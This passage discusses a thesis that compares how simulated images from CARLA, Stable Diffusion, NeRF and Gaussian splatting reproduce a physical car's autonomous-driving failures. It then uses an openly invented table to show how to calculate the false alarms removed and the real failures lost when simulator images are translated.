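One such thesis, Jannussi's *Sim-to-Real Autonomous Driving Testing via Scene Reconstruction and Neural Rendering*, contains the comparison that the other studies lack. Jannussi trained a DAVE-2-type network on real recordings and let it steer a full-size Volkswagen Passat along a street with irregularly parked cars while a human driver controlled the speed. The car attempted the route three times each in sunny, cloudy and snowy conditions. It finished all the sunny and cloudy runs but none of the snowy ones.

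Jannussi then rebuilt the street in CARLA, much as in *Cam2Sim*, and had the same network drive it at 10 km/h, three times in each condition with each of four kinds of image. The first was CARLA's own rendering. Stable Diffusion generated the second, producing each frame from the simulator's segmentation map, a map of individual vehicles, the car's coordinates and the previous frame. This is translation from label maps, since the rendered picture was not an input. The last two came from a neural radiance field (NeRF) and Gaussian splatting, which render new views from a 3D reconstruction of the recorded street and so are not translation methods.

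| Images | False alarms in the six runs without snow | Failures in the three snow runs | Average share of the route completed in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical car | – | 3 | 47% |
| CARLA rendering | 6 | 3 | 25% |
| Stable Diffusion | 4 | 3 | 16% |
| NeRF | 3 | 3 | 58% |
| Gaussian splatting | 0 | 3 | 70% |

The network failed every test in raw simulation, so all six failures without snow were false alarms. This differs greatly from the result in *Mind the Gap!*, probably because CARLA's rendering was unlike the real images this network had been trained on. Stable Diffusion removed two of the six false alarms, both in cloudy weather, and Gaussian splatting removed all six.

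Judged by verdicts alone, every method preserved all three real failures. The physical car failed each time in snow because it didn't turn sharply enough. With Stable Diffusion, the car left the road twice and hit another car once, after only about a sixth of the route. These failures differed in type from the real ones, so Stable Diffusion preserved no failures under the stricter definition. NeRF reproduced the right type of failure, but in a place where the real car had never failed. With Gaussian splatting, two of the three runs ended near a real failure. In the third, the car went further than it ever had in reality and stopped only because the method couldn't render views from positions outside the recording.

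Stable Diffusion preserved the snow failures partly because the network failed in seven of nine runs on its images. Images so bad that the network always crashed would also preserve every real failure. The network never passed in raw simulation, so the experiment couldn't test whether a translator reveals failures that raw simulation misses or adds false alarms.

The other measurements suggest why the translator did badly. In the cloudy runs that succeeded, the steering jittered about 50 percent more with Stable Diffusion than on the real car, and parked cars sometimes changed colour or shape between frames. Stable Diffusion still scored as the steadiest of the three methods on structural similarity between neighbouring frames, because so many of its pixels stayed identical. It also placed vehicles more accurately than the other two by most measures in sunny and cloudy weather. The methods'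 order by FID matched their order in the driving, which is unusual, but three methods on one street are little evidence of a trend.

The experiment has only three scenarios, all run on the same street in the same weather, so they are not independent tests. The image generators also had an advantage they would not have in ordinary failure testing, because Jannussi trained them on recordings of the street from the physical drives. An engineer with a new simulated counterexample would have no such recording, and driving the scenario to get one would already show the result the translator was meant to predict.

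### Calculating what a translator removes and loses

A larger version would run the same network on many scenarios in raw simulation, in translated simulation and on the physical car. The translator's training data should exclude those scenarios. Each verdict should come from several runs, since even the real car's snow failures occurred anywhere from 34 to 70 percent of the way along the route. Here are invented results for 200 scenarios:

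| Raw simulation | Translated simulation | Physical pass | Physical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | 12 | 30 |
| Fail | Pass | 28 | 10 |
| Pass | Fail | 6 | 5 |
| Pass | Pass | 94 | 15 |

Raw simulation produced 80 failures. In 40 of them (12 + 28), the physical car passed, so these were false alarms. Translation removed 28 of the 40:

$$\text{false alarms removed} = \frac{28}{12 + 28} = 70\%.$$

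The other 40 raw failures were real, and translation lost 10 of them:

$$\text{true failures lost} = \frac{10}{30 + 10} = 25\%.$$

The two shares have to be read together, because a translator that turned 38 of the 80 failures into passes at random would remove about 48 percent of the false alarms and also lose about 48 percent of the real failures. The invented translator does better because it removes a much larger share of the false alarms than of the real failures. With 40 cases in each group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 82 percent for false alarms removed and from 14 to 40 percent for real failures lost.

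Counting only the failures that match the physical ones in place and type can change the result considerably. If physical driving produces 40 failures and 30 remain in the translated tests, the loss appears to be 10 failures, or 25 percent. But if 6 of those 30 happened on a different bend from the physical ones, the loss is 16 failures, or 40 percent.

The lower half of the table covers the scenarios that passed in raw simulation. The physical car also passed 100 of these, and translation produced false alarms in 6 of them. The physical car failed the other 20, and translation detected 5 of those failures. Overall, translation reduced false alarms from 40 to 18 but increased missed failures from 20 to 25. Engineers might accept this if they use the simulator to choose what to try on the track, but they should not if they use it to decide that a car needs no further testing.

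Even in this favourable example, the failures that disappeared after translation aren't safe to ignore, because 10 of the 38 were real. But 30 of the 42 that remained were real, so it makes sense to test those on the track first.

Physical testing takes up most of the time. At five minutes per test, as with the model car in *Mind the Gap!*, running all 200 scenarios three times would take 50 hours. A team that only wanted to calculate the two shares above could physically test just the 80 raw failures, which would take 20 hours. But it would not learn about new false alarms or missed failures, and in *Mind the Gap!* the missed failures were the larger problem.
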